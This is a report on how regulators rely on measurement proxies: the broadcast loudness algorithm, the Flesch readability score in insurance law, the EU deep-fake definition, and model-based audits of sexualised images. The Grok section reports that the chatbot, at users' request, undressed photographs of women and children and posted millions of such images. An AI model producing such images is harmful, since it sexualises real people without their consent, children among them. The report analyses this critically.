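A/85 relies on BS.1770, a four-step algorithm from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The current version is *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023).

The first is a filter called K-weighting, which adjusts each channel for the acoustic effect of the listener's head, modelled as a rigid sphere, and reduces low frequencies, to which people are less sensitive. The second step computes the average energy of each filtered channel $y_i$ over a period $T$:

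$$z_i = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T y_i(t)^2\,dt$$

The third step adds up the channels and converts the sum to a logarithmic scale:

$$L_K = -0.691 + 10\log_{10}\sum_i G_i z_i$$

The weight $G_i$ is 1 for the left, right and centre channels and 1.41 for the two surround channels, because sounds from behind may seem louder. The algorithm ignores the low-frequency effects channel. Loudness is measured in LKFS, and turning a signal up by one decibel raises the reading by 1 LKFS. Readings are normally negative, so −20 is louder than −24.

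The last step, gating, keeps quiet passages from lowering the average. The algorithm divides the sound into overlapping blocks of 400 milliseconds and discards those at or below −70 LKFS, which is close to silence. It averages the rest, discards every block that is 10 dB or more below this average, and averages the remaining blocks. A commercial with 15 seconds of speech at −24 LKFS and 15 seconds of silence would measure −24 LKFS with gating and about −27 LKFS without it.

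### The listening tests

The ITU compared the algorithm with human hearing in three experiments. Listeners adjusted the volume of clips from real broadcasts, CDs and DVDs until each seemed as loud as a fixed recording of a woman speaking English. The volume they chose showed how loud the clip had seemed.

| Experiment | Listeners | Clips | Correlation with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97, at five sites | 96 mono | 0.979 |
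| Second | 20 | 96 mono, about half of them music | 0.985 |
| Third | 20 | 48 mono, 48 stereo, 48 multichannel | 0.980 |
| All clips together | | 336 | 0.977 |

The first experiment compared ten commercial loudness meters with two very simple formulas. One of the formulas, the basis of today's algorithm, performed best, though some of the more elaborate meters, which modelled human hearing in detail, did about as well statistically. Some of the losing competitors suggested that the clips had not been varied enough, so for the second experiment the organisers invited them to submit clips that the winning formula would measure poorly, a kind of test that few model judges have faced. Only two competitors did, and the correlation was as high as before.

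A high correlation can hide a constant error, as it did with the judge that scored everything too low. That matters little here because the rule compares two readings from the same algorithm, so a constant error cancels out. An error that affected commercials more than dialogue would not cancel, but the algorithm did well across the whole collection of clips, which included advertisements, drama, sport and news.

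The tests were done before the ITU added gating to the algorithm, so the correlations don't measure how well the gate works. Listeners also matched the loudness of looped clips in a laboratory, which is different from having a commercial interrupt a film. The results therefore support the algorithm as a measure of loudness but not of annoyance. The ITU cautions that the reading is an estimate whose accuracy depends on the listener, the material and the listening conditions, and that the algorithm is generally unsuitable for pure tones.

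### Why viewers still complain

Complaints about loud commercials fell after the rules took effect but have risen again. In *Updates to the Commission's Rules Implementing the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act* (2025), the FCC counted about 750 complaints about broadcast, cable and satellite commercials in 2022, 825 in 2023 and at least 1,700 in 2024. These figures don't show how many commercials broke the rule, because people complain about what they hear, while the rule is based on average loudness measured in LKFS.

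One possible reason is that an average can hide a loud moment. The FCC mentioned anecdotal reports of advertisers who open with a very loud sound and then lower the volume enough to comply. It added in a footnote that A/85 excludes silent passages from the average but not very quiet ones. The footnote understates the effect of gating, because the second threshold excludes quiet passages too. The trade publication TV Tech explained in *Loudness monitoring* that gating prevents advertisers from making part of a commercial much louder by drastically lowering the volume elsewhere.

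An advertiser can still offset a loud opening with a quieter remainder, as long as the remainder isn't quiet enough for the gate to exclude it. Suppose the programme measures −24 LKFS, and a 30-second commercial has 5 seconds at −16.7 followed by 25 seconds at −33. The commercial averages −24, so the gate excludes only blocks at −34 or below. The whole commercial counts and it passes, even though it opens 7.3 decibels louder than the programme. If the quiet part were at −40, the gate would exclude it, and the commercial would fail with a reading of about −16.7. The European Broadcasting Union's guidance for short items deals with this by also limiting the loudest three seconds to 5 decibels above the target.

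The FCC asked in 2025 whether the standard should use something other than simple averaging, but it may not be able to make this change itself, because Congress told it to adopt a regulation "limited to" A/85 and any successor. Industry groups argued that the agency lacks the power to tighten the rules (Communications Daily, *Industry Groups Say FCC Can't Tighten CALM Act Rules*, 2025). Most of the consumers who commented seemed to want stricter rules. One said he would settle for commercials 6 decibels quieter than the programme. He objects to the rule that commercials may be as loud as the programme, so a better loudness formula would not satisfy him.

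The FCC does not appear to have changed its rules since then. In July 2026, ATSC published a new edition of A/85, *Establishing and Maintaining Audio Loudness*, with an annex on commercials, but the FCC's rules refer to the 2013 edition. The Act covers successors, but the FCC issued an order to adopt the 2013 edition, so the new one will probably need an order too.

### Streaming in California

The CALM Act does not cover streaming services, so California passed its own law, *SB 576* (2025) (CalMatters legislative database). Since 1 July 2026, streaming services with customers in the state may not play commercials louder than the video they accompany, "consistent with" the FCC's regulations. The Motion Picture Association had called the law unnecessary because many services were already adjusting the volume voluntarily. The bill's sponsor, Senator Thomas Umberg, said he was thinking of parents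 who finally get a baby to sleep, only for a loud advertisement to wake it (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). A sudden burst of sound could wake a baby even if the commercial's average loudness complied.

In September 2026 California enacted *SB 96* (2026), which extends the rule to user-generated video, music and podcasts. A June draft, *Bill Text* (2026) on LegiScan, would have applied the extension from 1 January 2027. The extension takes the formula beyond the conditions the ITU tested, because listeners in those tests used loudspeakers and many people listen to music and podcasts on headphones. It is also less clear what to compare a commercial with. If one plays between a lullaby and a heavy metal song, matching their average level will make it far too loud for the lullaby.

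### The Flesch score in insurance law

Rudolf Flesch, an Austrian-born writing expert, published his reading-ease formula in *A New Readability Yardstick* (1948):

$$\text{score} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and a higher score means easier reading. Consider two ways to make roughly the same promise:

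| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will pay if a flood harms your home. | 9 | 9 | 206.835 − 9.135 − 84.6 ≈ 113 |
| The company shall indemnify the policyholder for residential flood damage. | 10 | 23 | 206.835 − 10.15 − 194.58 ≈ 2 |

The sentences are almost equally long, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of syllables per word.

Many US states require insurance policies to reach a minimum readability score. A number of these laws follow the *Life and Health Insurance Policy Language Simplification Model Act*, a template by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' association. The template sets the minimum at 40, while Florida requires 45. Under the template's counting rules, a contraction is one word, and if a dictionary gives two equally acceptable pronunciations, the insurer may use the one with fewer syllables.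 When an insurer submits a policy for approval, one of its officers certifies the score.

### Whether a higher score means a clearer text

Flesch fitted the formula to passages from a reading test for schoolchildren. The score had a correlation of about 0.70 with how difficult the children found the passages, so it accounted for about half of the variation in difficulty. This is a respectable result for a formula that anyone can apply by hand, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the loudness algorithm. Schoolchildren reading test passages also have little in common with adults reading insurance policies.

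Legal texts can also be difficult for reasons the formula doesn't measure. For *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979), Robert and Veda Charrow had people explain standard jury instructions in their own words. Grammatical complexity made the instructions harder to understand, but sentence length alone did not. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson reported in *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022) that people had particular trouble remembering contract language in which one clause interrupts another. "The policy that the agent whom you called sold has lapsed" has this structure, but its Flesch score is 88, which counts as easy.

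Shortening the words and sentences in a text doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand, even if easy texts usually have short ones. In *Testing a Readable Writing Approach to Text Revision* (1982), Duffy and Kabance simplified the words and sentences of reading passages and tested them on Navy recruits. The changes greatly improved the readability scores but did little for comprehension. Writers who try to be clear tend to use short words, but they also put things in a sensible order and leave out what the reader doesn't need, and an editor who works only on the score may do neither.

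A drafter can raise a score without simplifying the text, because under the model act a semicolon or colon ends a sentence just as a full stop does. A 60-word sentence with an average of 1.6 syllables per word scores about 11. If the drafter replaces two of its commas with semicolons, so that it counts as three sentences of 20 words, the score rises to 51, which meets Florida's minimum.

Insurers may also leave out words that the policy defines, medical terms, and wording that the law requires. If the policy defines "indemnify" and "policyholder", the second sentence in the table above has 8 words and 14 syllables left to count, and its score rises from 2 to 51, though the reader still has to look up both words. These exemptions have a reason, since an insurer can't replace the name of a disease with a shorter one, but they mean that the official score may not describe the text people read.

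Word order makes no difference to the score either. "Home your harms flood a if pay will we" scores 113, the same as the original. The formula depends heavily on the writer having tried to make sense. It is more useful for identifying bad texts than for certifying good ones, because a policy that scores 2 is almost certainly hard to read, while one that scores 51 may or may not be clear.

### What made adoption possible

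Both formulas are highly reliable. One measures a recording and the other a printed text, which are stable and which either side of a dispute can examine. The formulas are public and fixed, so a broadcaster or insurer can calculate the result in advance, and a regulator who repeats the calculation should get the same number, apart from small differences in how programs count syllables. Many commercial AI classifiers lack this advantage because their scores for the same text can change over time. The formulas can also be revised, as BS.1770 has been several times since 2006, but the FCC's rules specify a particular edition of A/85, so an update to the algorithm doesn't automatically change a broadcaster's obligations.

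The formulas differ much more in validity. The ITU tested its algorithm on the kind of material the rule covers and invited critics to make the test harder, while the insurance laws rely on a formula fitted to children's reading passages. A formula evidently didn't need strong validation to be adopted, and ease of checking probably mattered more. Regulators have to review large numbers of policies, and a score of 40 is much easier to enforce than an instruction to write clearly.

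Legislatures also chose these proxies openly. Congress named A/85 in the statute, and state legislatures chose both the Flesch formula and the minimum score. People who object to a proxy know whom to lobby and can point to its flaws, as viewers did in the FCC's review. When an auditor or a court uses a model judge to apply a rule that mentions only human perception, nobody with the authority to change the rule has chosen the model as a proxy. The auditor then has to show that the model's answers match what the reference audience perceives, whereas a broadcaster doesn't have to show that A/85 matches what viewers hear.

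The CALM Act goes further in protecting broadcasters. A company that installs, uses and maintains the right equipment in a commercially reasonable manner "shall be deemed to be in compliance". For commercials inserted by others, the company can rely on certificates and periodic tests. If the FCC notices a pattern of complaints, the company has 30 days to carry out a 24-hour check of the channel. Complaints can therefore trigger a measurement but can't prove a violation. California's law refers to the FCC's regulations without specifying whether streaming services get the same protection.

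The Flesch score has a weaker legal effect. To count as readable in Florida, a policy must reach the minimum score and also avoid unnecessarily long or obscure words and constructions. Under the model act, the insurance commissioner can also approve a policy with a lower score, for instance if that reflects its readability more accurately. If a customer and an insurer disagree about an ambiguous clause, American courts generally interpret it in the customer's favour, even if the policy has a passing Flesch score.

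## Resemblance and apparent authenticity in the EU definition of deep fakes

The EU's rules on deep fakes contain no formula, unlike the rules on loud commercials and readable insurance policies, so somebody has to judge both resemblance and apparent authenticity. Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or ..." and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

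Article 50(4) gives this job to whoever uses the AI system. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake has had to disclose that the content is artificial, in a way that people can see or hear without special tools. Private use is exempt. If the deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. The duty applies whether or not the maker wanted to deceive anyone. The law firm Reed Smith points out that consent doesn't remove the duty either, so a company may have to label a realistic synthetic voice-over even if the speaker agreed to it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

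The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and other public interests. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deep fakes as one measure they can take. The article describes this content in nearly the same way as the AI Act does, but the European Commission notes that it applies whatever tool people used to make the content, so it also covers a forgery made by hand in Photoshop.

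### The four criteria

In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the Commission splits the definition into four criteria, all of which content must meet to be a deep fake. One is that the subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. This covers almost anything a camera could record, since "entities" include animals and other living things.

The content must also resemble its subject. The AI Act's preamble adds that the resemblance should be "appreciable", which the Commission takes to mean highly similar but not necessarily identical. Deployers, the Act's term for professional users, should compare the content with its subject objectively and look at distinctive features.

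The third criterion is that the subject exists, but the Commission interprets "exists" much more broadly than its ordinary meaning. The subject only has to be one that could plausibly exist or could have existed in the past. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can therefore be a deep fake. A depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not one, and neither is a video of mice arguing about cheese.

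This broad reading makes resemblance harder to apply. One can compare a cloned voice with the politician's real voice, but an AI video of a flood in an invented town has no original to compare it with. One can only judge whether it looks like footage of a real flood, which is a question about realism.

To be a deep fake, realistic content must also falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission accepts that photorealistic content is more likely to do so, but wants deployers to consider the content as a whole, including its message, where people will see it and what they expect there. Equally photorealistic content can therefore be classified differently. For example, a film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deep fake, because audiences don't expect the scenery to be genuine, but a film with a digitally de-aged actor probably is. An advertisement that shows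 a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is normally not a deep fake, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is would be.

Authenticity and truthfulness are separate grounds. Content is authentic if its source or creation is what it purports to be, and truthful if what it represents is correct. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. The results may be accurate, but the chief executive never gave the speech.

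### Whose impression counts

When deciding whether content is a deep fake, deployers have to consider the different kinds of people who can foreseeably see it, especially children, the elderly and people who know little about digital technology. If the content would appear authentic to these groups, that may be enough to make it a deep fake. The Commission explicitly rejects the approach used in the rule on chatbots, which depends on what would be obvious to an average member of the audience.

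The Act's wording lends itself to this reading. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, had already noted that "a person" is much broader than "an average person", and that children may believe an image that adults would not. They also criticized the definition for not specifying how much this person knows.

The Commission's guidelines don't specify how many viewers the content must fool or how credulous they may be. A rule that counted every possible viewer, including young children, would cover nearly all realistic AI images. The main limit is foreseeability. A company that shows a video only to subscribers or in a staff newsletter doesn't have to consider how the general public would react, but it does if it posts the same video on a public social media account.

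Meding and Sorge also point out that an image is not a deep fake if only an algorithm misidentifies it as a picture of an existing person, because the definition concerns human impressions. The reverse case matters more for model judges. An image that every model correctly classifies as artificial is still a deep fake if it would fool the people who see it.

### Origin, realism and apparent authenticity

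Automated tools tend to merge three separate questions: whether AI made the content, whether it looks real, and whether its audience would take it as authentic. The answers can differ:

| Content | Did AI make it? | Does it look real? | Would its audience take it as authentic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI video of a politician's speech, posted as news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-generated prairie behind real actors in a western | Yes | Yes | No |
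| Clumsy AI advertisement with a celebrity, aimed at pensioners | Yes | Not to most people | Some would |
| War footage from a video game, posted as news | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine photograph of a crumpled receipt | No | Not to everyone | Some would not |

A detector that finds a watermark establishes where the content came from, but neither that nor a realism score distinguishes the speech from the prairie. A realism score might also miss the advertisement. The choice of law matters for the game footage, because the Digital Services Act's measure can cover it even if no AI was involved.

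Platforms' rules for their users mostly concern realism. Instagram and YouTube require creators to label certain "photorealistic" content, and TikTok requires labels on realistic-looking scenes and people. None of these rules refers to the audience that the Commission has in mind.

### An audit of four platforms

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, turned the Commission's criteria into a codebook and used it to check how often platforms label deep fakes. In late August 2026, they searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords and collected 10,722 posts with an image or video. Fifteen keywords concerned topics where deep fakes could do public harm, such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and five concerned AI itself, such as "deepfake".

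Three of the researchers then coded a random sample of 500 posts, 400 from the risk keywords and 100 from the AI keywords. They first decided whether somebody had generated or manipulated the content beyond standard editing, by AI or any other means, and said yes only if they saw clear signs. If they said yes, they applied the four criteria, but for these the codebook required them to answer yes when in doubt. They also had to imagine a viewer with low digital literacy who watches the post once at normal speed. Finally, they recorded any visible disclosure in the image, such as a watermark.

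The researchers classified 177 posts as generated or manipulated and 75 of these as deep fakes. Forty-three of the deep fakes came from the risk keywords, and only 14 of those (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 47%. Among deep fakes with a known view count, the median was 160,000 views. The researchers consider their counts a lower bound, because the best fakes show no clear signs. Five posts that they had coded as unclear or as showing no signs of generation carried an AI label.

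In the full set of posts, 34% of those on Instagram had an AI label, compared with 21% on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. Nobody knows how many of the posts should have had a label, so these figures don't show which platform labels best. Rijsbosch and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't show that any platform broke the law. The Digital Services Act lists labels only as a possible measure.

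The researchers also used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, then tested whether platforms labelled them automatically. All but two of the files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. Some platforms do not accept images, so there were 59 uploads in total, of which the platforms labelled 36 (61%). The test covered only the detection of origin, and it was easier than detecting deliberate deception, since people who want to deceive can remove these signs.

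### How the codebook changed the legal test

Rijsbosch and colleagues found it too difficult to compare such varied posts with particular real subjects, so they replaced resemblance to a subject with realism of style. They asked whether the content convincingly imitated a genuine recording of the kind it appeared to be. The Commission's remarks on photorealism give this change some support, and its broad reading of "existing" makes something like it hard to avoid. But resemblance matters when the subject is a real person. Under the realism test, a photorealistic video of a man with a politician's name would pass even if he looked nothing like the politician.

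The change also means that the false-appearance criterion rarely affects the result. The codebook treats it as probably met if the other three criteria are met, and as not met if any of them fails. There are exceptions, such as a news report that clearly presents an AI clip as an example of AI, but in most cases a post counts as a deep fake if it shows something plausible in a realistic style.

Coders also had to ignore watermarks and captions that disclosed the use of AI. This makes sense in an audit of labels, since a well-labelled deep fake would otherwise not be counted. But it means that the 75 posts are those that might fool people if they had no disclosure, and some of them did have one. Of the 141 posts that the researchers attributed to AI or other 3D rendering, 31 had a visible mark, but 14 of these had only the small Gemini sign in a corner.

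A larger problem is that no viewers with low digital literacy took part. Three experts instead imagined how such viewers would react, and they might all be wrong even if they agreed perfectly.

### Agreement on each criterion

All three coders rated the first 50 posts, and varying pairs rated the roughly 450 that followed. The table gives percent agreement and Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings before they resolved disagreements through discussion.

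| Criterion | First 50: agreement | First 50: alpha | Rest: agreement | Rest: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, object, place, entity or event | 96.3% | 0.72 | 91.0% | 0.49 |
| Existing or plausible | 90.7% | 0.74 | 81.3% | 0.59 |
| Resemblance (realistic style) | 98.1% | 0.92 | 78.4% | 0.54 |
| False appearance | 82.1% | 0.60 | 89.1% | 0.67 |
| Deep fake overall | 85.2% | 0.68 | 84.3% | 0.68 |

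Resemblance went from by far the most reliable criterion to one of the least. An auditor who stopped after 50 posts would have concluded that coders rarely disagree about realism, and might have had a single person or a model judge it.

The first round also tested the criteria on fewer posts than it appears, because coders applied them only to posts they had already classified as generated, manipulated or unclear. The published percentages are consistent with 54 pairs of judgments, from roughly 20 posts, with one disagreement about resemblance. That disagreement alone accounts for the gap between an alpha of 0.92 and 1. Each further disagreement would have lowered alpha by about 0.08, so five more would have brought it close to the later figure. The second round's percentages are consistent with 29 disagreements on 134 posts. If coders apply the criteria to only about a third of posts, a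 calibration set needs about 150 posts to test the criteria on 50.

Bad luck in a small sample is probably not the whole explanation, because a first round with a single disagreement would have been very unlikely if the coders' true rate of agreement had been 78% from the start. The first posts may have been easier, or the coders may have been more careful while the codebook was fresh in their minds. A calibration round can't reveal either problem, so auditors should keep having two people code some of the posts until the end.

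The alpha for the overall label was 0.68 in both rounds. Coders can disagree about why a post fails and still agree that it isn't a deep fake. This agreement is good enough for estimating how many deep fakes there are, but less so for deciding on a single post, where the deployer will want to know which criterion it met. Experts with a detailed codebook reached only 0.68, which also limits how well a model could match any one of them. Rijsbosch and colleagues did not test a model, and they leave to future work whether classifiers based on language models could apply the criteria at scale.

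### Vision-language models compared with people

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, are the obvious candidates. Several recent studies have asked both these models and people whether the same material was real or AI-made. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of faces and AI versions of them. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used the kind of pictures people submit in consumer disputes, such as damaged parcels, spoiled food and receipts. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used ASMR videos, which rely on close-ups and soft sounds to produce a pleasant tingling feeling.

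| Study | Material | People's accuracy | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 198 portraits | 85% (1,667 adults) | 58% to 93% (19 models) |
| Tan and colleagues | 1,400 evidence pictures | 65% (136 adults) | 66% to 79% (4 models) |
| Wang and colleagues | ASMR videos | 88% (10 adults) | 71% (best of 11 models) |

The scores in the first two rows give real and AI-made pictures equal weight. The models in the last two rows are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. In the portrait study, people in their twenties scored 88.5%. No model released by June 2026 clearly beat them, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8% a month later.

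People's accuracy also depends heavily on the material. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people watched short real and AI-made videos and judged them correctly only 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of the AI clips that started from a still image, but only 43% of those made from a text prompt.

Judges with similar accuracy can make very different errors. In the study of evidence pictures, the models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but they caught only 44% of the fakes on average, and only 6% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, the generator whose images were hardest to detect. People caught 65% of the fakes overall and about half of those from that generator, but they also mistook 36% of the real photographs for fakes. For real receipts the figure was 51%, often because of creases that any crumpled paper would have.

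On portraits, Claude Fable 5 identified every fake but labelled 23% of the real photographs AI-made, while Llama 4 Maverick labelled nearly everything real. People of every age showed almost no bias toward answering "real" or "AI-made". Models' answers can also be unstable. When Kim and colleagues varied the four labelled examples given to each model before the test, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once over six runs, though some of these changes were random variation between runs.

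### Why a better detector can be a worse judge

All of these studies tested whether people and models could identify an image's origin, which has a correct answer. Whether an audience would take the image as authentic is a separate question, and a model's high accuracy can be a disadvantage in answering it. People in their sixties judged only 66% of the portraits correctly, and since they showed no bias toward either answer, about a third of the AI portraits must have passed as real. Claude Fable 5 did not mistake any of them for real. An auditor who relied on its verdicts would therefore conclude that none of the portraits would falsely appear authentic. A good model judge for this criterion has to predict people's mistakes, including those of the people most easily fooled.

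The evidence on whether models can do this is discouraging. Tan and colleagues measured whether people and models were right about the same pictures, and found correlations of only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. Adding more models to a panel would therefore mostly repeat the same errors. All four models missed the same 39% of the fakes, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their errors had been independent.

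People sometimes use knowledge that the models don't seem to use. One fake picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited the natural textures and lighting. The picture did look realistic, but the participant doubted that anyone would have had such a plate to photograph.

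One could instead use a synthetic respondent, a language model prompted to answer as if it were a person of a given kind. Kim and colleagues tried this with four models and 60 portraits, asking the models to answer as a typical participant in their twenties or sixties. Accuracy moved by no more than 3.8 percentage points from the neutral prompt, whereas the real difference between these age groups is 23 points. GPT-5.5 even did slightly better when playing the older person. This was a small pilot with a simple prompt, so a more elaborate method might work, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a model asked to imagine a vulnerable viewer is doing so.

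There is less research on realism itself. *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features* (2025) treats judging how real an image looks as a separate task from detecting its origin, and describes it as underexplored. *ImagenWorld* (2026) examined a related question, the quality of AI images, and compared a vision-language model's ratings with those of people. The rank correlations between the model and the human raters ranged from 0.57 for coherence to 0.70 for how well an image matched the prompt, about as high as those between people. But the model was too lenient about flaws that people consistently noticed, such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. A model with this weakness would overestimate how real an image looks to a human viewer.

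Watermarks can also make a detector a misleading measure of realism. Wang and colleagues found that models' detection scores dropped by about 30 points on average without watermarks. A model that relies on a watermark may correctly identify a video's origin without assessing how real the video looks.

### One post under the four criteria

Suppose a home insurer posts a ten-second AI video on its public Instagram account. Brown water pours down a shopping street and carries away two cars while somebody screams. The town is invented, and the caption reads "Are you covered?" The insurer knows that AI made the video, but an outside auditor would have to establish this first.

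| Criterion | Likely answer | Can a model tell from the video? |
|---|---|---|
| Person, object, place, entity or event | Met: it shows a street, cars and a flood | Yes |
| Existing | Met: the town is invented, but such floods happen | Yes |
| Resemblance | Met if it looks like real phone footage, as there is no real street to compare it with | Partly, though it may overlook flaws that people notice |
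| False appearance | Probably met | No, because the answer depends on the audience and setting |

To judge false appearance, a model would need at least the caption and the account name. It would also need information about who is likely to see the post, and whether they would read the caption or just watch the video while scrolling. The date could matter too, because more people will take the video for news if a storm is hitting the region that week.

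Now suppose the insurer shows the same video only in a training course for its claims handlers, who know that it is a simulation. The video probably isn't a deep fake there, because this audience doesn't expect real footage. A model given only the video can't distinguish the two cases, so if it classifies one correctly, it will misclassify the other.

The insurer could supply some of the missing context. Reed Smith advises businesses to document their intended audience and the channels they expect content to travel through, and an auditor could include this record in the prompt. The prompt would then describe who the viewers are, but not how they would react. To find out, the auditor could show the video to a few dozen older Instagram users and ask them what they think they are watching. That would be impractical for thousands of posts, but a panel of such viewers could rate a sample, and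 a replacement test could then show whether a model can rate the rest in their place.

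## Counting sexualised images made by Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly posted more than four million images on the social network X in under two weeks around New Year 2026. Users replied to photographs of women and children and asked Grok to undress the people in them or put them in bikinis. Three researchers could code 500 posts by hand to check how platforms label deep fakes, but there were too many Grok images to code this way.

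That January, three organisations estimated how common Grok's sexualised images were, and two of them also looked for people who appeared to be children. Whether an image is sexualised and whether someone in it looks like a child both depend on how a viewer perceives the image, but AI models made most of these judgments.

### The three audits

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two models to analyse 525,000 images for the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. One picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether the images were sexual. The journalists then checked a selection of posts by hand. The article links to Grounding DINO, which finds objects matching a written description, and to OpenAI's moderation service.

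The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) gives a higher estimate in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). CCDH drew a random sample from the 4.6 million images it counted and classified the sample with an AI tool.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite whether each image showed a person, what gender and age the person appeared to be, whether the person was in minimal attire, and whether the image showed a recognisable public figure.

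| | New York Times | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images judged | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random | 20,000, collected without filtering by content |
| What counted | Sexual images of women | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or images with sexual fluids | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
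| Human check | A selection of posts | Images of apparent children | 100 images, plus those of people who looked 18 or younger |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million | None |

The first two audits covered nearly the same number of images, so the gap between 1.8 and 3.0 million comes almost entirely from the share each classed as sexualised. Applying CCDH's 65% to the 4.4 million images the Times counted would give 2.9 million. But CCDH's share includes images of men. In AI Forensics' sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women. If the same share applies here, about 2.3 million of the 2.9 million images showed women.

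The last half million could easily come from using two models in a row, because an image counted only if it passed both. If each model caught 90% of what it should and their misses were independent, the pair would catch 81%, reducing 2.3 million to 1.9 million. The Times may also have excluded more images of ordinary swimwear than CCDH did. It published no error rates but called its estimate conservative.

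AI Forensics' 53% is harder to compare with the others. Most of its sampling period came before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and demand surged. Bouchaud didn't extrapolate to a total, which was sensible because the sample wasn't random. A manual check of 100 images "confirmed these fractions", but a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Even if the percentages match, the model may have labelled the wrong images, since false alarms and misses can cancel out.

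The same measure is more informative about change over time. AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that the share of images with minimal attire fell below 10% by 13–14 January, after X had restricted image generation to paying users. Model error could not plausibly explain a drop from about half to less than a tenth.

### What the F1 of 95% covers

CCDH reports that its tool had an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 95% on a single label, whether an image was a photorealistic sexualised image of a person. The score does not cover age, but some coverage did not make this limit clear. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), which identifies the tool as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, says the tool assessed photorealism, sexual content and age, then gives 95% as the model's accuracy.

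An F1 score doesn't show whether a count is too high or too low. The true number of sexualised images equals the number of flags multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If both are 95%, false alarms and misses cancel, and 65% is correct. But a model with 100% recall and 90.5% precision also has an F1 of 95%, as does one with 90.5% recall and 100% precision. The true share would be 59% in the first case and 72% in the second, so the true number could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million images. This assumes that the images CCDH used to test its tool resembled the rest. By comparison, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. CCDH could have removed most of the uncertainty left by the F1 score by publishing precision and recall separately.

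Even a perfect F1 would only show that the tool correctly applied CCDH's broad definition, which includes anyone in swimwear, whatever they are doing. This makes labelling easier, because the model often only has to recognise a bikini, but it also means that an ordinary beach photograph would count as sexualised. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image filters under changing rules, contains a sample social media policy that blocks sexually suggestive poses but allows swimwear. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would be sexualised under CCDH's definition but could be acceptable under that policy.

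The bikini pictures could still be harmful. Often the harm was that somebody had altered a woman's photograph without asking her, which the finished image doesn't show. CCDH says it can't tell how many images were made without consent because it didn't collect the prompts or the original photographs. AI Forensics argues that laws limited to sexually explicit content are too narrow, and gives the example of an AI image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. None of the three audits would have counted that image if she was otherwise fully dressed.

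Models may also apply the same definition differently to men and women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, warns that detectors of sexual content tend to flag more images of women than of men as suggestive. This is one reason to be cautious about the 81%, although Bouchaud asked about clothing, which probably leaves less room for such bias than asking whether an image is sexual.

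### Errors in a rare category

CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000, or about 0.5%. Scaling this up to 4.6 million images gives an estimate of 23,338. Because the category is so rare, errors that would hardly affect the estimate for a common category can make this one very inaccurate.

The correction uses sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of all other images that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged. If $\pi$ is the true share of the category, the share that the classifier flags, $q$, consists of the cases it catches and its false alarms:

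$$q = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

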